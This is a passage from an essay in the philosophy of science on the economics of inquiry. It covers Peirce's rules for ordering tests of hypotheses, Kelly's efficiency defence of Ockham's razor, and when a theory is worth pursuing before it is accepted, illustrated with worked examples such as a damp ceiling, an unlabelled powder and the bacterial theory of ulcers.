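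Peirce's model of a bold investigator was Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the chemical elements in a rough table and used it to describe in detail three undiscovered elements, now called gallium, scandium and germanium. If the table had been a coincidence, the descriptions would almost certainly have been wrong. Peirce thought that a mere sceptic would not do such an experiment justice, and that an investigator too attached to a theory would shrink from testing it so boldly.

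McLaughlin (2011), in *In Pursuit of Resistance*, interprets Peirce's economic advice as a whole to mean that the best way to conduct an inquiry is to follow the path of greatest resistance, and that inquirers who are short of money should look for as much resistance as they can afford. This interpretation fits his advice about predictions very well. It fits his advice about cheap tests less easily, because that advice depends on a test's cost as well as its difficulty. The cuneiform hypotheses, as Peirce describes them, deserved an early test because they would be refuted quickly.

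### Where the rule breaks down

Ranking hypotheses by probability divided by cost gives the best order only under strict conditions. In *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information*, Ottosen and Jensen (2012) list these conditions for repairing a machine: there is only one fault, each repair addresses a different fault, the cost of a step does not depend on earlier steps, and no steps merely gather information. Dropping any of these conditions without restriction makes the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best order quickly in every case as the list of possible steps grows.

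Real tests are often inconclusive. A slow leak might not register on the householder's water meter. Lidbetter gives the rule for tests that can miss a true hypothesis but never confirm a false one. The searcher multiplies the current probability of each hypothesis by the chance that its test would detect it, divides by the test's cost, and runs the test with the highest result. If the test finds nothing, the searcher lowers the probability of that hypothesis and calculates again. If the meter would catch a leaking pipe only one time in five, the pipe's ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The householder should then test for condensation first, call the roofer second and read the meter last, even though the meter is the cheapest test.

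Lidbetter's rule assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a search of the right box finds it half the time. After one failed search, the probability that the object is in that box drops from a half to a third, so the searcher tries the other. But a meter that cannot register a slow leak will miss it every night, so there is no point in reading it again.

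Tests can also raise false alarms, as when a toilet cistern that never stops filling turns the meter. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of research on the order of tests, explains that the inquirer may then stop at a wrong answer. The inquirer therefore can't identify the best plan by the cost of testing alone, and must also put a price on mistakes or limit their probability.

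Shared costs can also change the best order. If the householder has to clear out a cupboard to reach the loft, she can inspect the pipe and the underside of the roof on the same trip. Ottosen and Jensen work through an example with six possible repairs, each costing 1. Two are within reach, two are behind a cover that costs 1 to open and close, and two are behind a cover that costs 2. If the mechanic charges the whole cost of a cover to the first repair behind it, the simple rule starts with one of the repairs within reach, and the expected cost is 4.83. Treating the two repairs behind the cover that costs 1 as a package and doing them first lowers the expected cost to 4.71. The saving is under 3 per cent here, but it would grow if the shared cost were the main expense, as it is when several hypotheses need the same telescope.

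Elimination can make the last test unnecessary. If the householder were certain that her list was complete, she could rule out the pipe and condensation and blame the roof without calling the roofer, which would reduce her expected cost from 7.6 to 2.6. Ünlüyurt reports the same ratio order for this case, but an example with two hypotheses shows that it can fail. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 and a test costing 2, and the other has a probability of 0.1 and a test costing 1. The ratios favour testing the first, but either test would settle the matter, so the inquirer should choose the cheaper one. In research it is seldom safe to skip the last test, because the list may be incomplete. Penzias and Wilson could have eliminated all but one of the explanations on their list and still been wrong to accept the one that remained.

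The rule also treats every true hypothesis as equally worth finding. Kalagnanam and Henrion could ignore this limitation because their mechanics always ended by repairing the faulty part. But some diseases do far more harm than others if they go untreated, so a doctor would need to know what the information is worth as well as what it costs.

Peirce worried that the probabilities might be worthless. Lidbetter reviews the extreme case, in which an opponent chooses the hiding place to waste as much of the searcher's time as possible. If tests are conclusive, the searcher's best defence is to arrange the boxes in a circle, pick a starting point at random with chances proportional to cost, and search round the circle from there. With costs of 10, 2 and 1, the expected cost is about 10.5 wherever the object is. The householder would begin with the roofer ten times out of thirteen, which is nearly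 the opposite of Peirce's advice. But no opponent chose the cause of her damp patch. If she has no idea which cause is likeliest, she can treat all three as equally probable. Under the rule, she would then take the cheapest test first, at an expected cost of about 5.7.

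## How one test helps or hinders the next

Some failed tests do much more than others to make the next choice easier. The rule of probability divided by cost does not account for this difference, since under it a failure only removes one hypothesis from the list. In the 1901 essay, Peirce therefore looked for three qualities in a hypothesis that would help the inquirer after it failed, which he called caution, breadth and incomplexity (CP 7.220).

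### Caution and the game of twenty questions

Peirce used the game of twenty questions to explain caution, which means testing the smallest parts of a hypothesis one at a time. One player thinks of an object, real or fictitious, that all educated people have heard of. The others may ask twenty yes-or-no questions and must then guess the object.

Peirce said that in the game of twenty questions, good questioners always succeed and those who follow a preconceived idea almost always fail. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty answers can pick out one object from 1,048,576, and Peirce reckoned that fewer than a million objects are well known to everyone. He concluded that twenty skilful hypotheses will find out "what two hundred thousand stupid ones might fail to do". A player who named those 1,048,576 objects one at a time would have only a 19 per cent chance of success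 after 200,000 guesses.

The same arithmetic applies to a chemist with an unlabelled jar of white powder. Suppose the powder is a compound of sodium or potassium, either a chloride or a sulphate, and either pure or mixed with sand. That makes eight hypotheses, which the chemist considers equally probable, and three tests always identify the right one. A flame test identifies the metal, since sodium burns yellow and potassium lilac. A barium solution turns cloudy if the powder is a sulphate, and water leaves any sand undissolved.

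The chemist could instead compare the powder with a reference sample of each possible mixture, using an instrument that shows only whether the two match. She might find the match on the first comparison, or she might need seven, since seven failures would leave only one mixture. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8, or 4.375 comparisons. A failed comparison rules out only one of the eight hypotheses, while the flame test rules out four whatever colour appears.

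Peirce gave a mathematical version in 1902. Someone looking for the law connecting two quantities, x and y, might suppose that y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ and so on, and try to determine all the coefficients at once. He advised instead asking first whether y has a constant term, then whether it grows without limit as x does, then whether its increases are roughly proportional to those of x.

He also claimed that caution would have saved physicists half a century on the theory of light. "What does a ray consist of?" has no yes-or-no answer, so he thought they should have begun by asking whether a ray is the same all along its length. Diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, showed that it is not. He thought they should then have asked whether a ray is the same on all sides, and that an experiment to find out would soon have revealed polarization. This estimate has little historical support,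 because asking the right small question does not guarantee that anyone will think of the right experiment. Newton asked in his *Opticks* whether rays have sides, because light behaved oddly in certain crystals, but another century passed before Étienne-Louis Malus discovered in 1808 that reflection polarizes light.

### Where halving stops paying

Splitting a hypothesis saves money only if the partial tests are cheap enough. If each of the chemist's three tests cost more than about 1.46 times as much as a comparison, she would do better to make comparisons. Twenty questions also depends on truthful answers. If each answer had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a player would get twenty correct answers only 36 per cent of the time, and a single error can eliminate the half of the remaining objects that contains the right one.

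Sometimes it is better to test a whole hypothesis first than its smallest part. Suppose a faded label gives the chemist 90 per cent confidence that the powder is pure potassium chloride, and the other seven hypotheses share the remaining 10 per cent equally. She should compare the powder with potassium chloride first. Nine times out of ten she will need no further tests. Otherwise she has seven hypotheses left, which the three partial tests can separate in 20/7, or about 2.86, tests on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.1 × 2.86, or about 1.29 tests, compared with three if she uses only the partial tests.

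The flame test has become a poor first test because the chemist can already guess its result. It would show potassium with a probability of about 0.94, while the comparison would succeed with a probability of 0.9, which is closer to an even bet. Information theory measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits:

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

An answer with even odds carries 1 bit, and an answer that the chemist already knows carries none.

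| Situation | Flame test | Comparison with potassium chloride |
|---|---|---|
| All eight hypotheses equally probable | 1.00 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Potassium chloride at 90 per cent | 0.32 bits | 0.47 bits |

If all the questions take the same resources to answer, the best one is therefore the one whose answer is most uncertain. In this example, the comparison has the more uncertain result once the probability of potassium chloride passes 4/11, or about 0.36, and from that point starting with the comparison also gives the lowest average number of tests. Over a series of questions, the rule can fall slightly short of the best plan. With five hypotheses at probabilities of 35, 17, 17, 16 and 15 per cent, always choosing the question with the most uncertain answer takes 2.33 questions on average, against 2.30 for the best plan.

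The two totals for the chemist, 3 and 1.29, also help explain a maxim that Peirce stated without explanation in 1902. He recommended choosing an inquiry with only one attractive hypothesis over an inquiry with several equally attractive ones. An inquirer with a single favourite can expect to finish sooner, provided that the favourite is as probable as the inquirer thinks. Players lose at twenty questions when they give a probability of 0.9 to a hunch that deserves one in a million.

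### Parts that cannot be tested alone

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. They need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, including assumptions about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but they cannot deduce which. In one of Duhem's examples, Newton's theory treated light as a stream of particles and implied that it travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, this showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but the mistake might have been in the assumptions about how water acts on the particles. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose the body as a whole because he cannot take it apart and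 examine each piece, as a watchmaker can with a watch.

A broken lamp shows how Peirce's advice to risk one part of a hypothesis at a time can fail. Suppose the bulb has burned out and the fuse has blown. The owner changes the bulb, sees no light and puts the old bulb back. Then she changes the fuse and again sees no light. She concludes that neither part is faulty, but each replacement could have restored the light only if the other part was working.

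She can avoid this problem by trying the bulb in a lamp she knows works. The test still depends on background assumptions, but she has good reason to trust them, so a failed prediction counts more heavily against the hypothesis. Suppose a prediction will come true if and only if a hypothesis and a background assumption are both true, and the two are independent. If the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and the assumption 0.95, a failed prediction lowers the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.05 and that of the assumption only to about 0.90. If both start at 0.5, both fall to one third, and the inquirer has little idea what to try next.

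Duhem could answer that her confidence in the second lamp also rests on assumptions. That matters to someone who wants a conclusive refutation, but an inquirer deciding what to test next only needs to know where the fault probably lies. Caution therefore works well in subjects where people have already checked the instruments and the background theory, and badly in new ones, where almost everything is in doubt at once. Peirce came close to saying this when he advised choosing a hypothesis whose elements are well understood, so that no unknown complications can add to the expense.

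### Breadth

An inquirer who has isolated one part of a hypothesis can ask whether that part also explains other phenomena. For this reason, Peirce called breadth the correlative of caution (CP 7.221). His example was the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a swarm of moving molecules. It was proposed to explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Peirce thought the theory attracted little attention at first, and deserved little. After physicists discovered the conservation of energy, they found that the theory could also explain processes that run in only one direction, such as the passage of heat from a hot body to a cold one, and this raised its standing. With so many molecules moving at random, heat spreads out and practically never becomes concentrated again.

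Peirce thought that physicists should then ask at once whether every one-way process has this kind of explanation. If so, one general result saves them from repeating the work in each field. If there are several explanations, physicists can work out what follows from each and so learn to tell them apart. He expected great economy from either answer, provided that finding it did not take too many resources. He gave historians a related rule. If they cannot decide which of two hypotheses to test first, they should widen the range of facts the hypotheses must explain and see whether one then has a clear advantage.

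A broad hypothesis is also easier to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives a standard example. The claim that all ravens are black is refutable because, if it is false, someone who keeps observing ravens will eventually see one that is not black. It is not verifiable, since no finite number of black ravens rules out a white one later. Observers can verify the opposite claim, that some raven is not black, by finding one such bird, but they can never refute it.

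Any bird that refutes the claim that all ravens in Norway are black also refutes the general claim that all ravens are black, but a white raven in Canada refutes only the general claim. The general claim therefore cannot be more probable than the Norwegian one, and someone who ranked hypotheses by probability would test the Norwegian claim first. But someone testing the general claim can look wherever ravens are easiest to observe, and has more chances of finding a mistake. If a false hypothesis has a 30 per cent chance of failing in any one field, and the fields are independent, checking five fields has an 83 per cent chance of exposing it.

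A hypothesis loses this advantage if it applies more widely only because it is vague or has a separate clause for each field. Peirce preferred general hypotheses to special ones only if they were more general "by being simpler". If they were general because they were complicated, he said, the inquirer had to look more closely at the resources needed to test them.

### Incomplexity

Peirce wanted hypotheses that give a good "leave", the billiards term for the position of the balls after a shot, which decides how easy the next shot will be. Comparing a hypothesis with the facts may suggest what to try next even if the hypothesis does not fit, and he thought simple hypotheses do this best. An inquirer who suspects that y = a + bx² might therefore start with y = cx, a straight line through the origin, because the errors will be easier to interpret.

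Suppose a physicist rolls a ball down a gentle ramp and measures how far it has gone after each second. She fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and gets a distance of 40t − 20, where t is the time in seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Measured distance (cm) | Distance on the line (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
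| 2 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 4 | 160 | 140 | +20 |

The line is wrong, since it starts the ball 20 centimetres behind its starting point. But its errors follow a smooth curve, high at both ends and low in the middle. From one second to the next they change by −30, −10, +10 and +30. These changes increase by 20 each time, which is what a missing t² term produces. The physicist tries a formula with a t² term and finds that the distance is 10t².

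Suppose she had begun with a more flexible formula, with terms up to t⁴. Its five adjustable constants let it fit any five points exactly. If she had misread the distance at three seconds as 100 centimetres instead of 90, the curve would fit that point too. It would then predict that the ball would be at 150 centimetres after five seconds, having rolled ten centimetres back up the ramp. She would need another measurement to learn that something was wrong, and even then she would not know which of the five constants to suspect.

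Peirce's demonstration used the atomic weights of the chemical elements (CP 7.221–222). He supposed that the weights rise by 2.5 units at each step from potassium, at 39, and compared the results with the measured values. Most of the first 24 elements came out within one unit, but tellurium was six units too heavy. He took this and similar discrepancies as a sign that undiscovered elements were contaminating the samples, though he admitted that chemists had looked for impurities in tellurium and found none, and he did not claim much for the hypothesis. There were no such impurities, and tellurium is heavy for its place in the table because its atoms are mostly heavy isotopes, versions of the element with extra neutrons, which nobody knew about in 1901. Peirce had found a real anomaly by using the simple rule, but the rule did not help him explain it.

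*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which a model can be simple. It can have few components, or it can have tight constraints, so that it can match only a few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and electrons, is simple only in the second sense, since it has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. How much a test helps the next one depends on the constraints, because a model that can match almost any data leaves hardly any errors to learn from. Dubova and colleagues also point out that very complex models have succeeded in some fields, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. This is compatible with Peirce's advice, which concerns what to try first. He recommended starting with a very simple hypothesis even when the inquirer expects a more complicated one to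 be nearer the truth.

### Simplicity as a sign of truth

Many philosophers and scientists make the bolder claim that simple theories are more likely to be true. People often read this claim into Ockham's razor, the principle, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who considered it an ultimate principle "that simplicity is evidence for truth". Peirce leaned the same way at times. In 1902 he argued that an inquirer who already trusts the mind's power to reach the truth has to assume hardly anything more to expect the truth to be close to our natural way of thinking.

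The philosopher Kevin Kelly has attacked this use of simplicity. *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth* (Kelly 2004) compares a fixed preference for simple theories to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which cannot indicate the temperature. *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth* (Kelly and Genin 2014) gives parity conservation as a case where the preference failed. Parity conservation had seemed so obviously right that the work that overturned it won a Nobel Prize.

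*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out a more careful argument from statisticians. A flexible theory spreads its probability over many possible results, so each gets little, while a simple theory concentrates its probability on a few. Suppose a simple theory allows ten results with a probability of 0.1 each, and a flexible one allows a hundred, including those ten, with a probability of 0.01 each. If an inquirer starts with even odds and observes one of the ten, the probability of the simple theory rises from 0.5 to 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91.

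Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, objects that this argument is circular. A theory with more adjustable constants can be true in more ways, so an inquirer who starts by giving the theories equal odds already gives each complex possibility less probability than each simple one. In the example, the ten-to-one result is exactly the bias that was present before any data arrived. The result also depends on how the inquirer describes the problem, because an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another.

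### Kelly's efficiency argument

Kelly defends preferring simple theories without claiming that they are more probable. He judges a method of inquiry by how many false answers it gives on the way to the truth, how many times it changes its answer, and how late those changes come. He proves that, under certain conditions, an inquirer does best in the worst case by always choosing the simplest theory compatible with the data and keeping it for as long as it remains the simplest. Every change of answer can affect other projects, because people may have built further conclusions on the abandoned answer.

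The proof concerns what Kelly calls effects. An effect that exists shows up eventually, though perhaps very late, and one that does not exist never shows up. Curvature in a graph is an example. If the true graph is even slightly curved, a precise enough measurement will eventually rule out every straight line, but if it is straight, no correct measurement ever will. The complexity of a theory is the number of effects it includes.

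Suppose one physicist's theory includes only the effects she has already seen, while another physicist starts by guessing that there is an effect nobody has seen. His method has to lead to the truth in every case, including the case in which there are no effects, so he must give up his guess if nothing shows up for long enough. If the effect then appears, he has to change his mind a second time. The first physicist changes her mind only when an effect appears.

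| Effects that exist | Most changes of mind, simplest theory first | Most changes of mind, after guessing an unseen effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the worst case, the guess leads to an extra change of mind, however complex the truth is. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, explains how Kelly also avoids making simplicity depend on language. Kelly ranks theories by the order in which a maximally efficient method would choose them. This order depends on the question and the possible evidence, not on the wording.

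*Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* reports a theorem that a method which never returns to an answer it has abandoned must follow Ockham's razor, and that an answer counts as simplest exactly when further evidence could refute it. "The graph is straight" meets this condition, because if it is false, some measurement will eventually refute it. "The graph is curved" fails it, because if the graph is in fact straight, measurements will never rule out a curve too slight to measure.

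Kelly's theorem makes the strong assumptions that only finitely many effects exist, that each eventually appears, and that the inquirer follows a method certain to reach the truth in the end. Fitzpatrick doubts that scientists are often in this position. The theorem also compares methods by their worst case at each level of complexity, because across all levels together every method can face any number of reversals. This is pessimistic, much like choosing a search plan to defeat an opponent who hid the object.

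Kelly acknowledges that guessing ahead can lead to fewer changes of mind on average. Suppose the question is only whether any effect exists, and the probability is 0.3 that none does, 0.6 that one appears early, and 0.1 that one appears late. Someone who answers "none" until an effect appears will change her mind 0.7 times on average. Someone who answers "at least one" and gives up only after the early period will change his mind once if there is no effect and twice if it comes late, or 0.5 times on average. Kelly shows that waiting for an effect would have a general advantage on average only given a prior bias towards the simple answer, which he set out to avoid.

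Fitzpatrick's main criticism is that the theorem gives us no reason to trust the simplest theory today. A rival to current aerodynamics could agree with all the evidence so far but predict that aircraft will start to fall out of the sky tomorrow. If we reject the rival only because it is more complicated, and complicated theories are bad only because they may require an extra change of mind in the long run, then passengers flying tomorrow have no grounds for confidence. He grants that Kelly has shown that preferring simplicity is a rational strategy of inquiry.

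A rational strategy may be enough for the economy of research. The criticism applies to accepting a theory and relying on its predictions, and a physicist can try a straight line first without relying on it. Peirce's case for incomplexity is even less exposed to this criticism, since he gives a reason to test the simple hypothesis, not to accept it. But he proved nothing about incomplexity, and the atomic weights show that even when one test leaves researchers well placed for the next, their next hypothesis may not be a good one.

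### When the three qualities conflict

One kind of simplicity can conflict with another. In particle physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory with fewer conservation laws may need more hidden particles. Caution and breadth conflict more often, because a cautious inquirer risks as little as possible at once, and testing a broad hypothesis means risking a great deal. After listing all the qualities to be balanced, Peirce admitted that he ought to explain how to combine them, but decided that in ancient history the method was "too obvious for dispute" (CP 7.223).

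It is less obvious to the householder with the damp ceiling. She still puts the probability of a leaking roof at 0.5, of condensation at 0.3 and of a leaking pipe at 0.2. The tests take 10 hours, 2 hours and 1 hour respectively, and if she tests each explanation whole, in the best order, she finds the cause in 7.6 hours on average. But she has now also found mould behind a wardrobe and peeling paint in the bathroom, and expects to spend five hours on each.

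The cautious first step is to ask only whether the water reaches the ceiling from above, which she can find out in an hour by looking at the upper side of the plaster. If it does, she reads the meter and then, if necessary, calls the roofer. If not, she tests for condensation. The expected time for the ceiling is 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.3 hours. Caution saves her very little time here, because the roofer's visit accounts for the largest share of the expected time under either plan.

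She could instead start with the broader hypothesis that damp air throughout the house explains the ceiling, the mould and the paint together. Testing it would take three hours, with humidity readings in all three rooms. If the hypothesis is right, she saves the three hours that the cautious plan would have taken for a ceiling with condensation, and the ten hours for the mould and the paint. If it is wrong, she has wasted three hours. She should therefore run the broad test first if the hypothesis has a probability above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The probability cannot be higher than 30 per cent, because damp air throughout the house would have to include condensation on the ceiling.

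Incomplexity favours the hypothesis that the patch grows in proportion to the rainfall. She does not expect this to hold exactly, since a roof may leak only when the wind is in the west. But she could draw a pencil line round the patch every morning, note the weather, and learn from the exceptions. Growth on dry days would make her suspect the pipe, and growth after cold nights would make her suspect condensation. The record would take only a few minutes a day, but she would need to keep it for about a month, and if the roof is leaking, a month of rain could ruin the ceiling.

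## Pursuing a theory without accepting it

A householder can test her ideas about a damp ceiling within a few weeks, but a scientific theory may need decades of work before anyone can test it fairly. For most of that time, the scientists developing it will be working on a theory that has less evidence for it than an older rival has.

### The problem of innovation

A new theory has hardly any evidence, because nobody has worked out its predictions or run experiments to check them. If scientists worked only on theories that already had strong evidence, nobody ever would, and no new theory could gain support. But scientists who do take up a new theory strangely seem to be ignoring the evidence. Fischer explains that this is known as the problem of innovation, and quotes Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan's 1989 statement of it.

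In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn wrote that people who embrace a new paradigm (roughly, a new way of doing research) early on must often do so "in defiance of the evidence". They know only that the older paradigm has failed to solve a few problems, so Kuhn concluded that they decide on faith. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, find two phases in his account. In the first, a few supporters may have only a sense of the theory's beauty to go on, and they often turn out to be wrong. In the second, supporters who have developed the theory far enough can offer arguments that persuade other scientists. This explains how new theories survive, but it does not show that the early supporters had a good reason to pursue them.

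### Laudan's rule

Larry Laudan thought scientists could have good reasons for working on a theory that they had no good reason to accept. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he said that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems. But he thought it was always rational to pursue a research tradition (a family of related theories) that is solving problems faster than its rivals.

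Suppose an old theory has solved 200 problems and solves one more each year, while a new theory has solved 10 and solves five more each year. Scientists should accept the old theory for now, but they have good reason to work on the new one. If both rates continue, the new theory will overtake the old one in about 48 years.

The rule depends on counting solved problems. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, replied to critics that a theory solves a problem if, given the initial conditions, it logically implies the fact to be explained, even if the theory is false. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars. Laudan argued that the count is finite because it includes only facts that people have already observed. But he admitted that philosophers still needed clear criteria for telling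 problems apart and weighing their importance. Five planets appear to move backwards, and without such criteria Ptolemy could get credit for solving one problem or five.

Laudan's historical example was the atomic theory that John Dalton proposed in the early nineteenth century. Most chemists then explained reactions by elective affinities, the tendency of each element to combine more readily with some elements than with others. The affinity theory had gathered support for a century and accounted for many reactions, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton's theory predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and that if two elements form several compounds, the proportions are related by simple multiples. For instance, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and 32 grams in carbon dioxide. Chemists could therefore compare the weights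 of atoms by weighing compounds, and they soon had a long list of problems they knew how to solve.

Chemists could pursue Dalton's atomic theory even though part of it was wrong. Dalton assumed that atoms combine in the simplest possible way, so he thought water contained one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen per gram of hydrogen, which on his assumption makes an oxygen atom 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. The true figure is about 16, because water contains two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. Chemists who worked on the theory without accepting everything in it could discover this mistake instead of repeating it.

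### Problems with the rate of progress

Joining a fast-moving field makes some sense. Fischer suggests that such a field keeps producing new questions and still has easy ones left, whereas in a field that has stood still for years, somebody has probably answered the easy ones already.

But a new theory has no rate of progress yet. Laudan's rule could give a chemist a reason to join Dalton's followers once they were publishing results, but it could not have given Dalton a reason to start. Fischer concludes that the rule doesn't really solve the problem of innovation, since it leaves out the people who take up a theory first. Paul Feyerabend raised a broader form of this objection, that nobody can judge how a theory will perform without first doing research on it.

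A theory may not keep solving problems at its past rate. If the new theory in the example solved five problems a year for ten years, and its rate then halved every decade, it would never solve more than 100 further problems and would never catch up with the old theory. A slow field can also speed up. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and have since searched for other new particles for more than a decade without a conclusive finding. Fischer argues that this poor record is not enough to reject a new collider, because the collider would reach unexplored energies.

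Particle physics also shows how much a field's apparent rate of progress depends on the period chosen. The field looks almost stalled if the period starts in 2013, but it looks like one of the most successful programmes in science if the period starts in 1950. Laudan did not say how long the period should be.

A theory's rate of progress also depends on how many people work on it. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. After a productive first decade, it stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and drifted out of mainstream physics, then revived in the later 1950s as more physicists took it up. If only theories with a high rate of progress were worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing for those thirty years.

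However, *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), which criticises Laudan's rule with the controversy over cognitive science in mind, states it as a one-way conditional: *if* a research tradition is progressing faster than its rivals, it is rational to pursue it. General relativity therefore shows only that the rule misses some theories that deserve work. The rule could also recommend the wrong theories, since a tradition may solve many problems simply because many researchers work on it.

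Dividing the rate by the number of researchers is an obvious fix, but it works only for theories that someone is already working on. If 100 people solve 20 problems a year with one theory, and two people solve one problem a year with another, the rates per person are 0.2 and 0.5, so the neglected theory looks better. If nobody is working on a theory yet, as with a new idea, the rate per person is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

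### Proven and untested fertility

A year before Laudan's book appeared, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished what a theory has achieved from what it might still achieve. He called the first proven fertility, or P-fertility, which *The Fertility of Theories* (2009) describes as a theory's capacity to be successfully modified over time to explain new data or insights. Untested fertility, or U-fertility, is a theory's untried potential for development. A theory has high U-fertility if it is likely to solve outstanding problems, connect separate fields or open up new ones.

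McMullin thought that a theory's fertility counts as evidence of its truth only once it is proven. According to *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, he considered proven fertility at least as good a reason as the successful prediction of new facts to accept realism, the view that successful theories describe the world roughly as it is. A theory whose fertility is untested may have only weak evidence behind it, because a theory that suggests a great deal of new research makes many unchecked claims, any of which could be wrong.

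In these terms, Laudan used proven fertility to estimate untested fertility. Fischer thinks McMullin separated the two kinds of fertility too sharply, because past performance is often a useful guide to future performance. McMullin also did not specify how to recognise untested fertility in a theory with no track record. Later philosophers have tried to do this by listing signs of promise.

### Ulcers and invariants

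In 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. According to *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022), the evidence looked strong. Much research supported the acid theory, treatments based on it worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Around 1980, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began working on the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers.

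Marshall and Warren had observed bacteria in samples from stomachs, and they knew that the 1954 study had not used silver stain, which makes such bacteria easier to see. These facts showed that the bacterial theory might be true, though they did not make it more probable than the acid theory. Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that people at first considered the theory preposterous. Marshall and Warren reported the bacteria in 1983, but a panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend treating ulcers with antibiotics until 1994.

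Fleisher supposes that a reasonable person in 1980 would have given the bacterial theory a probability of about 0.15, although almost nobody was working on it. Suppose that there were twenty research groups, that one of the two theories was true, and that each group working on the true theory had an independent one in five chance of establishing it. If all twenty groups worked on the acid theory, the chance of finding the true cause would be 84.0 per cent. If one of them moved to the bacterial theory, the chance would rise to 86.8 per cent. The twentieth group would add about 0.2 percentage points by joining the other nineteen, but 3 points by working alone on bacteria. The best division would be fourteen groups on acid and six on bacteria, with a 92.3 per cent chance of success. As in Peirce's rule for dividing a budget, effort should go where the next portion adds most, which may be the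 less probable theory.

Fleisher points out that experts' neglect of a theory counts in favor of working on it but against believing it. The experts may have good reasons for thinking the theory false, but the first person to study it may also learn more than the hundredth person to study its rival.

Neglect alone does not make a theory worth pursuing. Hardly any geologists study the theory that the Earth is flat, for example, and that is not a reason to study it. Fleisher also requires a theory to be a live option, meaning there is some evidence for it or a good reason to discount the evidence against it. If the bacterial theory had had a probability of one in a million, the twentieth group would have contributed far more by working on the popular theory.

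A theory can also deserve acceptance but offer little further work. An example from mathematics is the study of invariants, quantities that stay the same when the coordinates change. Rotating the axes of a graph changes the coefficients of ax² + bxy + cy², but not b² − 4ac. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found such quantities by long calculations. In 1890 David Hilbert proved by an abstract argument that for each kind of expression, a finite list of invariants generates all the rest. Mathematicians accepted his result, and research on invariants soon dwindled.

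The philosopher Thomas Nickles, whom Fischer cites, contrasts Hilbert's work with James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA. They also solved a long-standing problem, but the structure suggested how genetic material is copied, and this started a new field.

Hilbert had not solved every problem about invariants. In the 1960s David Mumford used some of Hilbert's ideas to revive the subject, so mathematicians may have left it too soon. They were still right to accept Hilbert's theorem, but accepting it did not settle whether they should keep working in the field.

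### What astronomers disagreed about after Copernicus

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published an astronomical system with the Sun at the centre. Kuhn argued that the astronomers who disagreed about it valued the same qualities in a theory but weighed or interpreted them differently. Copernicus could explain more simply why planets seem to move backwards, since this happens when the Earth overtakes them or they overtake it. But he needed epicycles, small circles that travel round larger ones, to predict the planets' positions as accurately as the best Earth-centred systems. A moving Earth also contradicted Aristotle's physics, which explained why stones fall.

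Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that astronomers disagreed mainly about which system would be better after more work, not about which was already better. When Copernicus began, no developed Sun-centred system existed for him to prefer. According to Lichtenstein, Copernicus judged that Earth-centred astronomy was unlikely to become both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different idea.

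Lichtenstein's best evidence is how much the two sides agreed on. Earlier astronomers had used the equant, a point away from the centre of a planet's circle from which the planet's speed would look constant. Copernicus did without equants. Tycho Brahe and several astronomers at Wittenberg admired this, but tried to do it with the Earth still at the centre. Jean-Baptiste Morin later adapted Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits to an Earth-centred system.

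Astronomers also generally agreed that the conflict with Aristotle's physics was a problem for Copernicus. Some responded by keeping the Earth still, while others, including Kepler and Galileo, developed a physics in which it could move. Lichtenstein concludes that the weaknesses of an otherwise promising theory can attract scientists by showing them where there is work to do.

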